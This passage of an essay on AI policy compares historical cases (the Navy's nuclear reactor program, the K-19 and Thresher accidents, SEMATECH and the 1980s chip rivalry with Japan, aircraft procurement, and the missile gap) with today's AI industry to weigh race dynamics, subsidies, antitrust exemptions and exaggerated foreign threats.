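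Congress paid for the Navy's reactors, so the program did not have to match a competitor's price or make a profit. The Navy bought them from companies such as Westinghouse, but Rickover's engineers set the requirements and could reject the work. An accident would also have hurt the Navy directly, because crews slept a short distance from the reactor and ports at home and abroad could have refused entry to nuclear ships.

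The Soviet navy's experience shows that public money and military discipline don't ensure safety by themselves. Its first nuclear submarine went to sea in 1958, more than three years after *Nautilus*, and the navy hurried to catch up. In 1961, the reactor on the submarine K-19 lost its coolant. Crew members entered the compartment to build an emergency cooling system, and eight of them died of radiation exposure within weeks. Like the US Navy, the Soviet navy had no shareholders and faced the same rivalry, but it was behind. This fits the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team with a large lead can take more precautions. Rickover's authority and his support in Congress probably mattered as well, because a lead gives people time for safety work but doesn't make them do it.

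The US Navy was strict about reactor safety for years before it applied the same care to the rest of the submarine. In 1963 the submarine *Thresher* sank with 129 people aboard, most likely after a pipe outside the reactor system failed. The Navy created a program called SUBSAFE, which checks the parts that keep water out and let a submarine surface, only after this disaster.

The closest equivalent in AI would be a developer that remains responsible for a model as long as it is in use, with a customer who can reject the model. Some military contracts come closer to this arrangement than chatbots do. Most of the people a dangerous model could harm are not its buyers, and its developer's staff are no more exposed to the danger than anyone else.

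### Computer chips and the Japanese threat

In the 1980s, American chip makers warned about Japan, a military ally. The threat to their business was real, since Japanese companies had taken over much of the market for memory chips and by 1986 sold more chips worldwide than American companies did. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represented American manufacturers, filed a trade complaint in 1985. Under an agreement the next year, Japan was to stop selling chips below cost and buy more foreign ones.

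National security became a bigger part of the argument in 1987, when a Pentagon advisory board warned that American weapons would come to depend on foreign chips. Fourteen American companies founded a research consortium called SEMATECH that year, and the Pentagon gave it about $100 million a year, which the members matched. It worked mainly on manufacturing methods and equipment. Three years earlier, Congress had reduced the antitrust risk for companies doing joint research, partly to help them compete with Japan. The rivalry helped justify both public money and lighter regulation.

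American companies regained the lead in world chip sales by 1993, but SEMATECH may have contributed little to this. Intel did well in microprocessors, which were more profitable than memory chips, and South Korean companies took business from Japanese ones. Irwin and Klenow (1996) estimated in *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* that membership led companies to spend less on research overall, apparently because they stopped duplicating each other's work. If so, the consortium was useful to its members, who might have paid for it without federal money. They gave up federal funding after 1996.

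The chip makers were right about Japan's success, whereas the missile gap was not real. But a correct claim about a rival does not show that a proposed subsidy will work. The measures also hurt some American companies. The 1986 agreement raised the price of memory chips for computer makers, and T. J. Rodgers, who ran the smaller chip company Cypress Semiconductor, complained that SEMATECH served the large firms. In Nvidia and Anthropic's dispute over exports, too, a policy for beating a foreign rival can help one American company at another's expense.

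The antitrust change may be the most useful precedent for AI safety. Congress accepted that competitors sometimes need to work together, and it lowered the legal risk of doing so without ending competition between them. Amodei's proposal for companies to agree on safety standards and a slower pace raises a related legal problem. But an agreement to limit progress is more likely than joint research to harm customers, so developers would need a different exemption and closer supervision.

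### Where the parallels with AI fail

Aircraft makers in 1948 depended on the government to buy their planes. The $822 million that Congress added was about 25 times the industry's loss the year before, so a change in official opinion could decide whether a company survived. The largest AI developers sell mostly to businesses and consumers, so they have less reason to invent a threat to win orders, but more reason to cite one when opposing rules that would delay a product. Palantir and other companies that sell mainly to the government are more like the aircraft makers.

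Private insurers held back the nuclear industry by not offering companies enough coverage, until the government capped their liability in 1957. Investors have given AI developers enormous sums without such a cap. Washington therefore has less influence over whether the AI industry grows, but it could impose some rules without cutting off the industry's funding. Safety rules also matter more for AI than they did for reactors in 1957, because no insurer can stop a company from training a model and nothing comparable is slowing AI companies down.

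AI advances spread faster than reactors or bombers, which took years to build and required factories and trained workers even when a country copied the design. AI developers can learn from a rival's published model within months. Anyone can download and test many Chinese models, whereas American analysts in 1958 had to guess at missiles they could not see. A false claim about the quality of Chinese models should be easier to correct than the missile gap was, although testing models does not reveal a government's intentions. Policy may still be slow to adjust. The missile estimates took nearly four years to correct, and an AI error that lasted as long could outlast several generations of models.

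The historical evidence also took decades to become public. The CIA released its 1948 memo on Air Force alarmism in 2000 and its review of the missile gap in 2005. If records about AI take as long, the public may not learn until the 2060s or 2070s what officials privately believed about China when making decisions in 2026.
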